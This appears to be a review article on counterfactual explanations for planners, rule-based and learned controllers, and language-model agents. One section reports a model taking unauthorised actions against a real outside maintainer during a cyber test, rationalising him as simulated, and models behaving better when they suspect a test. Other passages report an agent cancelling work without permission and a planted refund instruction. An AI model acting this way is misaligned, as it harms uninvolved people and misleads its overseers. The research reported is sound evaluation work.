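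A restriction only removes plans, so the best plan for the restricted problem cannot be better than the best plan for the original one. If the operator's version turns out faster, the planner's first plan was not the best available. This happens because planners often return a good plan when finding the best one would take too long. Krarup and colleagues generated restrictions automatically, without targeting weaknesses in the original plans, and many of them led to better plans on the harder problems. For the same reason, the 19-minute lift route is only the fastest one the planner found in the time it had.

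To force an action into a plan, the software rewrites the problem in a form that an ordinary planner can solve. In a warehouse example, two robots, Tom and Jerry, have to store two pallets, and the original plan takes 20.003 time units. A user asks why Tom does not load the second pallet. The software gives the loading action an extra effect, a marker recording that Tom has loaded this pallet. It then adds the marker to the goal, so every valid plan must contain the action. The new plan takes 23.502 units. Its timetable shows that Jerry spends about 11 of them waiting to reach the shelf where Tom is working.

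This guarantees that the action appears in the plan, but the action may serve no purpose. When a user asks why Tom does not prepare a shelf that no pallet needs, Tom prepares it in the new plan and the rest of the plan stays much the same. An operator who had a use for the shelf in mind would have to ask a more specific question.

Most questions about plans seem to fit this approach. Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people animations of three plans and collected 168 questions, of which 151 fell into seven types that the software can handle. Participants most often asked why an action was in the plan at all (75 questions). They also asked why the plan used one action instead of another (35 questions). The participants were not operators, and for two of the three animations the researchers told them to ask only about decisions in the plan.

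The extra planning was usually quick. For each of the problems that Krarup and colleagues report in detail, the median delay compared with solving the original was under four seconds. The planner failed to solve 86 of 840 restricted problems within three minutes, and failures were most common when an action was forbidden (30 of 120). In a separate test, 20 people explored the warehouse plan. Half saw the differences between the two plans highlighted, and half saw the plans side by side without highlighting. Median satisfaction was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without. The test did not measure whether people accepted good plans and rejected bad ones.

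### When the planner finds nothing, or something worse

For the basement route, the method of Krarup and colleagues reports only that the planner found no plan. The route may be impossible, or the planner may have run out of time. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) explains impossible requests through conflicts between goals. A minimal conflict is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, but dropping any one of them makes the rest achievable.

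Suppose the robot must arrive with at least 20% of its battery left, and the basement route would leave it with 12%. The minimal conflict then consists of the basement route and the battery reserve. The answer to "why not the basement?" is that the robot would arrive with less than the required reserve. An operator who can recharge it at the laboratory may accept that. If a locked door blocked the basement, the route would be a conflict on its own, and dropping other goals would not help.

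The system accepts four types of question about a working plan: why it does not meet a goal, what would happen if it had to, whether it can, and how it could. Answers to the first three draw on the same conflicts between goals and differ only in wording. For a "how" question, the system returns the smallest sets of goals the operator could give up so that the plan can meet the new one. A language model identifies the type of question and the goal it concerns, a conventional planner and its explanation software compute the answer, and a language model puts the result into words. In a manual check of 100 questions, 91 were translated correctly.

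In the experiment, 131 people had up to 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon with 19 competing goals. One group could type questions or pick suggested ones, while the other chose from fixed templates. Their average scores were almost the same, 20.8 and 20.5 out of a possible 27, although the first group found its interface more helpful. The designers had added suggestions because people in a pilot study struggled to come up with questions, and 62% of the questions the first group asked were suggested ones. Letting people type freely was therefore not enough, because they also needed help deciding what to ask.

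When the operator's alternative is possible but worse, a list of differences may not reveal which one accounts for the cost. Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, look for the cause by removing conditions from the planning problem until both plans cost the same. Two measures grade each removal:

convergence = 1 − (gap in cost after the removal) / (gap in cost before it)

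perturbation = (change in the original plan's cost) / (original plan's cost)

For the hospital robot, removing the wait for the lift cuts the operator's plan to 14 minutes and leaves the original plan at 14. Convergence is 1 − 0/5 = 1 and perturbation is 0/14 = 0, the ideal result. Removing the delivery would also close the gap, since neither plan would take any time, but perturbation would be 14/14 = 1. The method ranks the first explanation higher, as people did in an earlier study of how they explain such differences.

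On standard test problems, the search took between 218 and 323 seconds on average, depending on the strategy, to find a first explanation that closed the gap. These averages exclude problems on which the search failed. Someone reviewing tomorrow's schedule could wait that long, but the operator of a robot about to set off probably could not.

Some planners may be able to answer faster because their search leaves a record of what they tried. In *Towards AI-based Air Traffic Control*, Srivatsa, Ganti and colleagues (2021) describe a system that recommends changes in speed, heading and altitude to keep aircraft apart. They argue that controllers need why-not explanations as well as reasons for the chosen action. The search tries small changes first. Once it finds a safe change, it skips every larger change that includes that one. Suppose the system recommends a small change of speed, and a controller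 asks why it did not add a five-degree turn. The record would show that the system never tested the combination, because the change of speed was safe on its own. For other alternatives, the record might show a conflict with another aircraft, or a safe action that ranked lower.

### Automation that follows written rules

In rule-based automation, people have written each rule, and a priority settles what happens when rules disagree. The method of Trapp and colleagues starts from the foil and works backwards:

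1. Find the rules that would produce the foil and the active rules that block it.
2. Compute the smallest changes that would disable a blocking rule, by making one of its conditions false, or override it, by activating a higher-priority rule that produces the foil. If another rule controls the condition in question, repeat the step for that rule.
3. Discard any set of more than three changes. Where the user could carry out some of the remaining candidates, discard those that the user could not.
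4. Rank what is left and turn the best candidate into a sentence.

To see the method at work, imagine a tank with a main pump and a standby pump. The tank is 85% full, and the operator expected the standby pump to start. Higher numbers take priority:

| Priority | Rule |
|---|---|
| 2 | If the tank is more than 80% full, start the standby pump |
| 3 | Between 22:00 and 06:00, keep the standby pump off |
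| 4 | If the emergency switch is on, start the standby pump |
| 5 | If the main pump is off, start the standby pump |

The controller's clock reads 22:50, so the night rule blocks the rule about the tank. An earlier time would have disabled the night rule. Turning on the emergency switch or turning off the main pump would have overridden the night rule. The method discards the change of time, because nobody can make it, and ranks the other two changes.

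The ranking uses four criteria: how many changes the candidate needs, how recently the required state last occurred, how many further changes would follow, and how usual the state is. A standard scoring procedure then favours the candidate closest to the best values and furthest from the worst. In the example, both candidates need one change. If the main pump was off this morning and nobody has touched the emergency switch for a year, turning off the main pump scores better on two criteria, although it would be a strange thing to do while the tank is filling up. The criteria do not include the operator's goal, but the count of further changes may lower the rank of some bad suggestions.

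The filter in step 3 suits a resident who wants the lights to work as expected, but it can hide what an operator needs when the data is wrong. Suppose the controller's clock is an hour fast and reads 22:50 when the real time is 21:50. The useful explanation is that the standby pump would have started if the time had been before 22:00, which the operator could check against a watch. An interface for operators should therefore keep the candidates that nobody can carry out, perhaps in a separate list.

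The software should also check its answer by running the rules again. In the paper's example, Alice wonders why a lamp is on. One active rule, with priority 4, turns it on after 5 p.m., and another, with priority 2, turns it on after sunset. A rule with priority 3 turns the lamp off when the room is empty. The paper's explanation is that the lamp would have been off if the room had been empty. But one of the two active rules outranks the empty-room rule whether high or low numbers take precedence, so the lamp would have stayed on. Simulating the empty room once would have shown the mistake. Trapp and colleagues also compared their counterfactuals with causal explanations in a study of 17 people, whose preferences depended partly on time pressure.

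### Controllers that learned what to do

A learned control policy, usually trained by long trial and error in a simulator, picks an action for each situation. It contains no written rules or plan to inspect, but an operator can still ask how the situation would have had to differ for the policy to act otherwise. The answer is a counterfactual state, which plays the same part as x′ for a classifier. The operator can also ask what would have happened if the policy had taken another action, and the answer is a comparison of two courses of events.

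XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming* gives answers of the first kind for an AI that commands a squad of marines in the video game StarCraft 2. After each episode, the player reads statements such as that the AI would have moved to a certain location if more than two enemies had been in the top half of the screen. The raw input is a set of screen maps, and players would learn little from changes to single points on them. The software therefore computes quantities that people can follow, such as the number of enemies in an area, and looks for changes in them that would alter the AI's action.

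It finds them using a second model, trained on several hundred episodes to predict the agent's actions from these quantities, rather than by running the agent itself. The second model was over 99% accurate on episodes held back for testing, but it may be less accurate on counterfactuals, since they describe situations that did not occur. "More than two enemies in the top half" also covers many arrangements, and the agent might not respond to all of them the same way. An operator could test a few by placing the enemies in the simulator and letting the agent act.

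Such statements could help an operator notice a faulty policy. For example, an operator has good reason to distrust a learned pump controller that would have acted differently on another day of the week given the same readings. The 99% figure measures how well one model predicts another. Only a test with people could show whether players who read the statements can tell a sound agent from a flawed one.

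*TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to connect a user's question to explanation tools for a learned controller, and demonstrates this on a system of four tanks. Users can propose a different action, behaviour or policy. For the tanks, these might be opening one valve further at 14:00, making gentler adjustments for ten minutes, or using a simple on-off controller. To answer, software can simulate the alternative from the recorded state and compare the resulting water levels with the original ones.

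This kind of comparison depends on how the tanks behave as well as what the controller does, so it is only as good as the simulation. If the simulated valve responds faster than the real one, the operator's alternative may look better than it would have been. TalkToAgent also requires users to state what the controller should have done. An operator often knows only the result they wanted, such as a steadier level in the second tank, and the paper leaves finding actions that would achieve a desired result to future work.

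### Does more control over the search help?

Kölmel and colleagues used the Karlsruhe sliders for a fairly clean test of whether operators understand the model better when they can adjust the search. They divided 64 students of technical subjects into three groups. The first group had no control over the search and always got the standard settings. For the second, the software set the sliders at random before each search. The third set the sliders themselves. Everyone saw the same ten cases, had 30 minutes, and could request as many sets of ten counterfactuals as they liked.

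Earlier comparisons had often given the interactive group more information as well as more control, so it was unclear which had helped. Here the groups received equivalent information. The inputs had letters for names so participants could not rely on knowledge of the subject. Three of the five inputs affected the model's decision, and they had to work out which.

| Average per group | Standard settings | Random settings | Settings chosen by the user |
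|---|---|---|---|
| Cases selected plus counterfactuals requested | 62.6 | 98.6 | 124.1 |
| Seconds spent per case | 65 | 114 | 52 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Tested understanding, out of 10 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 7 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |

People with control explored about twice as much as those with the standard settings, and they found the work more demanding and more frustrating. The groups' scores differed only slightly, and not significantly, on a test of which inputs mattered, what the model would decide in new cases and which change would reverse a decision. Their satisfaction with the explanations did not differ significantly either. The group with the standard settings rated its own understanding highest although it had learned no more than the others. Kölmel and colleagues suspect that seeing less of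 the system made people overconfident.

The users who set the sliders also removed inputs from the search about twice as often as the random settings did, probably to keep the task manageable. Some of their frustration may come from the sliders, because two neighbouring settings have nearly opposite effects. The search readily changes an input set to −4 but never changes one set to −5.

The result may not carry over to operators. With about 21 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit, and average scores above 7 out of 10 left limited room for improvement. Kölmel and colleagues point out that controls are probably useful only to people who have a hypothesis to test. Inputs called A to E gave participants no basis for one, whereas the operator who remembers last month's sensor fault does have one. Participants also couldn't enter their own values, so the study did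 not test plain what-if queries.

The study gives designers of control-room screens a reason to start with sensible default settings and not to rely on sliders to teach people how the model works. Kölmel and colleagues recommend controls with a clear purpose, such as ones with a short note on what an adjustment would test. For the pump, one such control could be a button that holds constant every reading someone has confirmed with a handheld meter and varies only the rest in the search.

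## Counterfactual questions about language models and their agents

An operator can ask a language model what would have changed its answer, which is impossible with the pump model. Suppose a language model has rated a 60-year-old man with a blood pressure of 135 at high risk of heart disease. If the operator asks what would have made the risk low, the model may reply with a self-generated counterfactual, such as a blood pressure of 110. The operator can also change the blood pressure to 110 and run the model again, as with a classifier. If the reply and the rerun disagree, the operator should believe the rerun, because the reply is only the model's prediction of its own behaviour.

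### What models write about their own answers

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured how good these predictions are. They used three yes-or-no tasks:

- whether a person earns more than $50,000, given age and education
- whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, given its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors
- whether a person has heart disease, given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol

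Each data set contained every combination of the permitted values, between 1,600 and 1,936 cases. The researchers described every case to the model in words, so they knew its answer to each one and could look up the closest case with the opposite answer. Nobody can do this for ordinary text, because there is no complete list of possible inputs.

They then asked seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, to revise each case so that their answer would change. To check a revision, they gave it to the same model in a new conversation, where the first answer could not influence the second.

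When models were asked only for a counterfactual, their revisions were usually valid but far larger than necessary. Mayne and colleagues measured the overshoot as how much farther the model's revision was from the original case than the closest valid revision was, on a scale where 1 is the distance between the extremes of the data set. All of o3's revisions were valid, but their average overshoot was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. Asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the data set 46% of the time.

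When asked for the smallest revision that would work, the models often revised too little. On the income task, the average share of valid revisions fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, the models found the smallest valid revision in 15% of cases, up from 3% when they weren't asked for it, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

The two errors would mislead an operator in opposite ways. Suppose the model's answer for the man with a blood pressure of 135 changes at 131. If the model gives 110 as the threshold, the operator will wrongly conclude that a small measurement error could not have affected the answer. If it gives 133, the operator may measure again, get 133 and expect a different answer, but the answer will stay the same.

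Mayne and colleagues ruled out several explanations for the failures. Twenty rewordings of the request and three other measures of distance made little difference. A blurred decision boundary did not explain the failures either, since 91% of one model's failed revisions still failed under all 50 rewordings of the original question. The reasoning models could also compare distances, picking the closest of four cases at least 98% of the time. But the models did not seem to try to predict their own answers. In 30 samples of reasoning from a version of DeepSeek-R1, the model never tried to work out what it would itself answer, and it often wrote as if some other model would make the decision. Telling the model to predict its own answers raised the share of valid revisions only from 21% to 23%. Mayne and colleagues point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting how it would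 behave in a separate conversation.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues later reported more favourable results in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026). They gave ten open models either a film review or a pair of sentences to classify, then asked each model to make a small edit to reverse its own classification. The models ranged from about 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Larger models also more often edited the words that human annotators had marked as the evidence.

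This does not contradict the earlier result. Swapping a few adjectives is often enough to turn a positive review into a negative one. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how much of the original text the edit kept, not how much larger the edit was than the smallest one that would have worked. Both studies used older models, so current ones may do better, but an operator can check a particular answer by running the edited input.

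Kalyvas and colleagues also found that an explanation can look better while becoming less accurate. When they told the models to name the key evidence before editing, the edits became smaller and agreed better with the human annotators, but they reversed the model's own classification less often. An operator who judges an explanation by whether it sounds like a good reason would have preferred these less accurate explanations.

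### Predicting the next answer from an explanation

A good explanation should let the operator predict what the model will do with an altered input. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. Suppose a model sorts maintenance requests and marks one as urgent, with the explanation that it mentions a burning smell. An operator who accepts this explanation will expect the model to rate the same request as less urgent if the smell is left out, and to mark a different request as urgent if it mentions the smell. The operator could test both predictions by running the model on those two requests.

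The income results of Mayne and colleagues can serve as a simple test of this kind. An operator who trusted the supposedly smallest changes would have predicted a new answer each time and been wrong in 64% of cases on average, so assuming that the answer never changed would have been more accurate. An operator who trusted the larger changes would have been right 97% of the time, but some of those predictions are too easy to be useful. For example, anyone could guess that a model will price the largest house in the data above $1.5 million, but that doesn't help the operator predict how the model will price a house with three bedrooms.

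### Why one rerun is not enough

Running the model again is a reliable check only if the model gives the same output each time it gets the same input. Language models usually pick each word at random from the likely continuations, so one input can produce different outputs. Mayne and colleagues turned this randomness off for every model that allowed it. The problem is worse with agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a browser or a database. A small difference in an early step can change everything that follows.

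In an invented example, an agent that plans maintenance work at the pump plant cancels an inspection without permission. The operator suspects that a sentence in the agent's instructions, "Clear the backlog by the end of the shift", led it to do this, and changes the sentence to "Work through the backlog in order of priority". On the next run, the agent does not cancel the inspection.

One good rerun after the edit is weak evidence that the original sentence was to blame. If the agent cancels the inspection in only 30% of runs with the original sentence, a rerun with no edit would go well 70% of the time. Even an operator who knew the 30% figure would need nine good reruns in a row before the probability of getting them by chance fell below 5% (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04).

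It is better to run both versions many times. Suppose the agent cancels the inspection in 12 of 40 runs with the original sentence and in 3 of 40 with the new one. Then:

difference = 12/40 − 3/40 = 0.300 − 0.075 = 0.225

standard error = √(0.300 × 0.700 / 40 + 0.075 × 0.925 / 40) ≈ 0.084

95% interval = 0.225 ± 1.96 × 0.084 ≈ 0.06 to 0.39

The new sentence lowers the rate by 22.5 percentage points, and the data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from about 6 to 39 points. The operator can be fairly confident that the sentence matters, but not about how much. The formula is only approximate when a count is as low as 3, though a method better suited to small counts gives nearly the same interval, 5 to 39. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many runs, or 160 of each version.

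The operator needs the 40 runs of the original version to estimate how often the agent cancels the inspection, and then compares that rate with the edited version's. The operator picked this case because it went wrong, but can't tell from one bad run whether the agent cancels the inspection in 5% of runs or 95%.

Randomness also weakens the conclusion an operator can draw from the counterfactual. With the pump model, lowering the vibration reading definitely changes the advice. Here, 12 of the 40 original runs did not go well, compared with 3 of the 40 edited runs. The operator can therefore say that the sentence made the cancellation more likely, but not that the inspection would certainly have gone ahead that morning without it.

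If an operator tries twenty edits that make no difference, about one will still produce a 95% interval that excludes zero, so a promising edit should be checked with a second set of runs. Stopping as soon as the results look good also exaggerates the effect. It is safer to fix the number of runs in advance or to stop at a chosen level of precision. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has released optstop, an open-source tool that keeps running an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough.

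### Replaying an incident with different facts

Repeated runs can also test a model's stated reason for its conduct. In July 2026, AISI was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it tried to tamper with a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt did no real-world harm.

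During the task, the model had described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. If this belief caused the attack, correcting it should have made an attack less likely. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

On long tasks, software regularly condenses an agent's record into a summary, and the agent continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and replaced wording that wrongly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. The agent continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access generated the results of the agent's actions. The researchers did 25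 runs at each of nine levels, from no additions to all 16.

The attack rate did not fall as the researchers added information. With all 16 additions, the model continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs, counting preparation for another attempt as continuing. That result is still compatible with a true rate as low as about 86%.

The additions did affect the model's answers when the researchers asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task. After about four additions, it answered more often than not that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. When the researchers added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. The prohibition therefore had a large effect on the model's conduct, while information about the victim had none, but an operator would expect a prohibition to work every time.

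This is strong but not conclusive evidence against the reason the model had given, because the researchers could edit the summary but not the belief itself. The model sometimes still wrote that the maintainer was simulated even when the opposite was written in the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 types of invalid argument for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the designers would never have made the exercise depend on a real stranger, which assumes that the attack was the intended solution. The researchers found no clearly invalid arguments for the opposite conclusion. They call this motivated reasoning, and suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions let them finish the task.

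Other models had the same problem to a lesser extent. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, since three models showed a clear gap between answer and conduct when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Neither question asked the models what they would do next, so their answers were not failed predictions of their own behavior. But an operator could be badly wrong to assume that an agent will avoid a step because it correctly answers that the step would be harmful.

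The rates also depend on where a replay starts. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic ran replays from one point in the record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. In the full runs, the rate was only nine of 43, or 21%, although that count covers a wider range of unauthorised actions. Full runs show how often the model took any unauthorised action, while a replay from a late point shows how often it went ahead once its other attempts had failed. An operator should start from the beginning to measure how common a problem is, but can start late to compare edits, because the bad action is then frequent enough for a difference to show up in 25 runs.

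### When an edit makes the model suspect a test

A sentence added to test the effect of one fact can have other effects too. Agents rarely find a note in their own records insisting that somebody is a real person, so a model may treat such a note as a hint that someone is watching its behavior. A lower rate of bad actions could then be due to either the stated fact or the hint of being watched.

The effect depends on what the model infers about its situation. If it infers that its surroundings are simulated, it may do things it would not do to real people, and the test will overstate the risk. If it infers that it is being tested, it may behave better than usual, and the test will understate the risk.

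Järviniemi and colleagues ran into both problems. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results because it suspected a simulation too often. In a separate test with 100 simulated scenarios, it stated in its reasoning in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. In the same test, Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, while its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% and another later Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, never did. The later models also suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of their conduct, so the researchers could not tell how much of the drop was due to better behaviour and how much to recognising the test.

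An operator can check for this by counting the runs in each version where the agent's reasoning mentions a test. Suppose there are 2 among the 40 runs with the original maintenance instructions and 18 among the 40 with the new ones. The fall from 12 cancellations to 3 might then come from the agent's suspicion rather than from removing the deadline. Excluding the suspicious runs would not solve the problem, because they may differ from the others in further ways. For instance, the agent may be more likely to become suspicious when it reads its instructions more carefully.

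A third version of the instructions that keeps the deadline but makes an equally conspicuous change would help more. If the rate falls by the same amount, the deadline was probably not the cause. Putting new information where the agent would normally find it, such as in a database entry, also helps.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested will miss some cases. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked about the purpose afterwards, it said its conduct was being tested in 45% of its answers. Some of those answers may have been guesses prompted by the question, so the true figure is uncertain.

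### Editing one step of an agent's record

When an agent fails after seventy steps, rewording its instructions and starting again is slow, and the same error may not come back. AGDebugger lets a developer go back to the point where things went wrong. Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, built it for teams of agents that work by sending each other messages. It works in three steps:

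1. Before an agent processes a message, the software saves the state of every agent in the team.
2. The developer picks an earlier message and edits it, and the software restores the state saved at that point.
3. The team continues from the edited message, and the screen shows the new course of events beside the old one.

Epperson and colleagues tried AGDebugger on two questions that a team of five agents kept getting wrong. One was about a statistic for a baseball player from 1977, and the team's failed attempt took 71 messages. Six people first looked for errors in the records, using AGDebugger for one record and a version without the editing features for the other. They described the errors equally well with both versions, though five of the six preferred AGDebugger. They spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before they edited anything.

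Eight other people then got a list of these errors and 30 minutes to steer the team to the right answer. They mostly gave more detailed instructions, simplified a task or changed the plan. Only two succeeded, even though all eight had experience with language models and knew the right answer. The participants still rated the ability to go back and edit at 4.9 out of 5 and said it helped them understand what the agents were doing. Finding out why a team fails is apparently easier than making it succeed. Epperson and colleagues list as an open problem how to tell whether an edit had any effect.

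Later work tries to find automatically which step to correct. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction alone would have turned failure into success. This assumes that someone can supply the ideal action for each step, but in practice a developer has to find a correction that works. *CausalFlow* (2026) searches for the smallest such corrections by replacing a step and rerunning the steps after it.

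The decisive step often comes before the one that does the damage. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund only carried out the earlier decision, so the correction should target that decision.

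Some methods look for the error without rerunning the agent. *FALAT* (2026) has a language model argue for and against several candidate steps, then judge whether correcting only one of them would make the final answer right. This takes much less computation, but it relies on a model's judgment about the counterfactual instead of a test. *Causal Agent Replay* reports that on Who&When, a benchmark for finding the cause of agent failures, the best accuracy at identifying the exact step was only about 14%.

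Rerunning can make a harmless step look decisive by chance. Suppose a team fails once but would succeed in 40% of reruns from any message, even with no correction. A developer who makes a pointless edit to each of 71 messages, and reruns once after each edit, will see about 28 of the reruns succeed. There is a 92% chance that at least one of the first five will succeed. Since the definition picks the earliest step whose correction turns failure into success, the developer would probably blame a message near the start that had nothing to do with the failure.

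The remedy is again to run the unedited version from the same point. These runs can also help locate the critical error. If the team succeeds in 8 of 20 unedited runs from message 20 but in none of 20 from message 30, the error probably lies between those messages. The developer can then use the remaining runs to test those ten messages before deciding whether to change an instruction or retrain the model.

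The restored state never exactly matches the original. AGDebugger returns a browsing agent to the same page and scroll position, but it cannot undo changes on the website's servers. This hardly matters for an agent that looks up baseball statistics. But if the maintenance agent has already sent the cancellation to a contractor, rerunning from an earlier step might send a second message that contradicts the first. To avoid this, the operator would have to replace the contractor with a simulation, as AISI did with the internet, and the agent may notice that the contractor is simulated.

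## How a true counterfactual can mislead

Rerunning a model shows whether a counterfactual is true of it, but an operator can still draw a false conclusion from a true counterfactual. The pump model would not have advised a shutdown at 5.2 mm/s, and it would not have advised one at 75 °C either. Somebody had to choose which of these two facts to show the operator.

### Choosing among true explanations

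Suppose the company that wrote the monitoring software also makes the vibration sensor, and knows that this sensor sometimes reads too high. If the software shows only the counterfactual about temperature, the operator will inspect the cooling and not the sensor, even though everything on the screen is true.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. Bob's model rejects Alice's loan application, and he tells her it would have accepted her if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later and succeeds. The model would also have accepted her if she had been a man. Bob had said he preferred explanations with fewer changes, so by his own standard he should have told her this instead.

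More generally, they define an explanation as cherry-picked if the models and methods in use could produce another for the same case that ranks higher by a stated criterion, with a fixed rule for ties. The motive for showing the explanation does not matter.

A provider can choose an explanation first and then pick a criterion that favours it. In another example, a loan applicant is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. One counterfactual changes her gender and raises her income to €28,000. Another gives her a permanent job, makes her a year older and raises her income to €26,000. The first changes fewer features, but the second is slightly closer by one common measure of distance (1.025, against 1.044 for the first). A lender that wants to hide the role of gender can therefore present the second and say that it ranks explanations by distance.

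The explainer has similar freedom in choosing the foil. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that a lender decides the interest rate as well as whether to lend, so an explanation of how to get a loan has to assume a particular rate. The lender could assume whichever rate earns it the most. An applicant who learns how to qualify for an expensive loan may never find out that a cheaper one was possible.

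### Why an auditor can rarely prove it

Hinns and colleagues examined whether an outside auditor could detect cherry-picking with three levels of access.

To give an auditor full access, the provider states its models, methods and criterion, and shares its code and random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices). In the test, a provider used DiCE to generate ten counterfactuals for each person in a standard data set, then secretly avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to choose by distance, the auditor could rerun the code and find closer counterfactuals. When it claimed to choose the fewest changes, the auditor found no better explanation for any of the first ten people, and had to check 100 to find eight for whom one existed.

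With partial access, the auditor lacks some of this information, such as the seeds, and cannot easily separate deliberate selection from chance. Hinns and colleagues compared searches that could change any feature with searches that could not change the sensitive ones, using the same 500 people each time. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the restricted search produced explanations with fewer changes on average, so the explanations that hid the sensitive features scored better on a standard measure of quality.

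An auditor who has only the explanations can almost never detect cherry-picking. An exception is when the explanations contradict a claim about the model. For example, a bank might say that its model is linear while its explanations imply that a higher income helps men and harms women, which is impossible in a linear model of income and gender.

These experiments used one data set and mostly one family of methods, so the figures could be very different elsewhere. Whatever further experiments find, an auditor with full access who reruns the stated procedure can show only that it could have produced the explanation. The rerun can't rule out that the provider tried other procedures and discarded the results.

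Hinns and colleagues therefore want to restrict the provider's choices in advance. They say software developers should let users control every random seed. Providers should publish all their settings, including how many times the search may query the model, and should use seeds from a list fixed beforehand. Auditors should rerun the search and vary the seeds. Regulators should agree on standard methods and criteria for each field, such as banking.

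Operators who can query the model have a simpler defence, which is to test any input they suspect. A plant could also require the software to show one counterfactual for each sensor, where one exists, to cover inputs the operators would not think to test.

### Taking a symptom for a cause

A true counterfactual can mislead an operator who mistakes a symptom of a fault for its cause. Suppose a worn bearing runs hot, and a model that has learned to associate heat with failure recommends stopping the pump. The operator reads that the model would have recommended running the pump if the temperature had been 75 °C, and points a fan at the bearing. The temperature reading drops and the recommendation changes, but the bearing keeps wearing out.

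Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether counterfactuals encourage this kind of mistake. Participants considered nine factors and had to advise a friend, Tom, on how to raise his salary. Some factors could plausibly raise a salary, such as an advanced degree. Others seemed irrelevant, such as an office plant, or looked more like results of a high salary, such as renting a penthouse.

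The first experiment divided 93 people into three groups. The control group saw only the factors. The second group also learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The third group got the same prediction plus a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone rated, from 0 to 100, whether they expected people with each factor to earn more, and whether they would recommend it to Tom as a way to raise his salary.

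People who saw the counterfactuals recommended more strongly than either of the other groups that Tom take steps such as buying a plant (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). Seeing only the prediction made no significant difference to recommendations (p = 0.74). But compared with seeing only the prediction, seeing the counterfactuals did not significantly change how well people thought factors such as owning a plant predicted salary (p = 0.36).

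The misreading occurred even though every counterfactual in the experiment named the model, stating what "the AI system would have predicted". In the second experiment, with 271 people, half of each group also saw a warning. For people who saw counterfactuals, the warning stated that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations did not show which factors cause a higher salary.

The warning lowered the recommendations of people who saw counterfactuals (p = 0.01), to a level not significantly different from that of people who saw only the prediction. This may not have undone the AI system's whole effect, because without a warning, people who saw only the prediction already gave stronger recommendations than the control group in this experiment (p = 0.02).

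The first experiment found a fairly small effect, and it measured people's beliefs about causes only indirectly, through their recommendations. Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as large for topics people know less well, which would be a concern for new operators, but they did not test this. Participants also saw the warning again just before they answered, so it is unclear whether it would still work on someone who had seen it every shift for a year. A specific note beside the temperature reading, stating that cooling the bearing does not repair it, might stay effective for longer.

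The word "counterfactual" may add to the confusion, because it also has a causal use. According to *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025), the two uses differ in their purpose, their assumptions and whether they concern causes or correlations.

### Changing one input when others move with it

Acting on a counterfactual can also change inputs that it holds fixed. Barocas and colleagues describe a lender whose model uses income and length of employment. The lender tells an applicant that a higher income would have secured the loan. If the applicant takes a better-paid job, their length of employment drops to zero, and the model may reject them again. If they wait for a raise in their present job, both inputs go up, so a smaller raise than the one stated may be enough. The explanation didn't mention length of employment, so the applicant had no reason to think changing jobs was risky.

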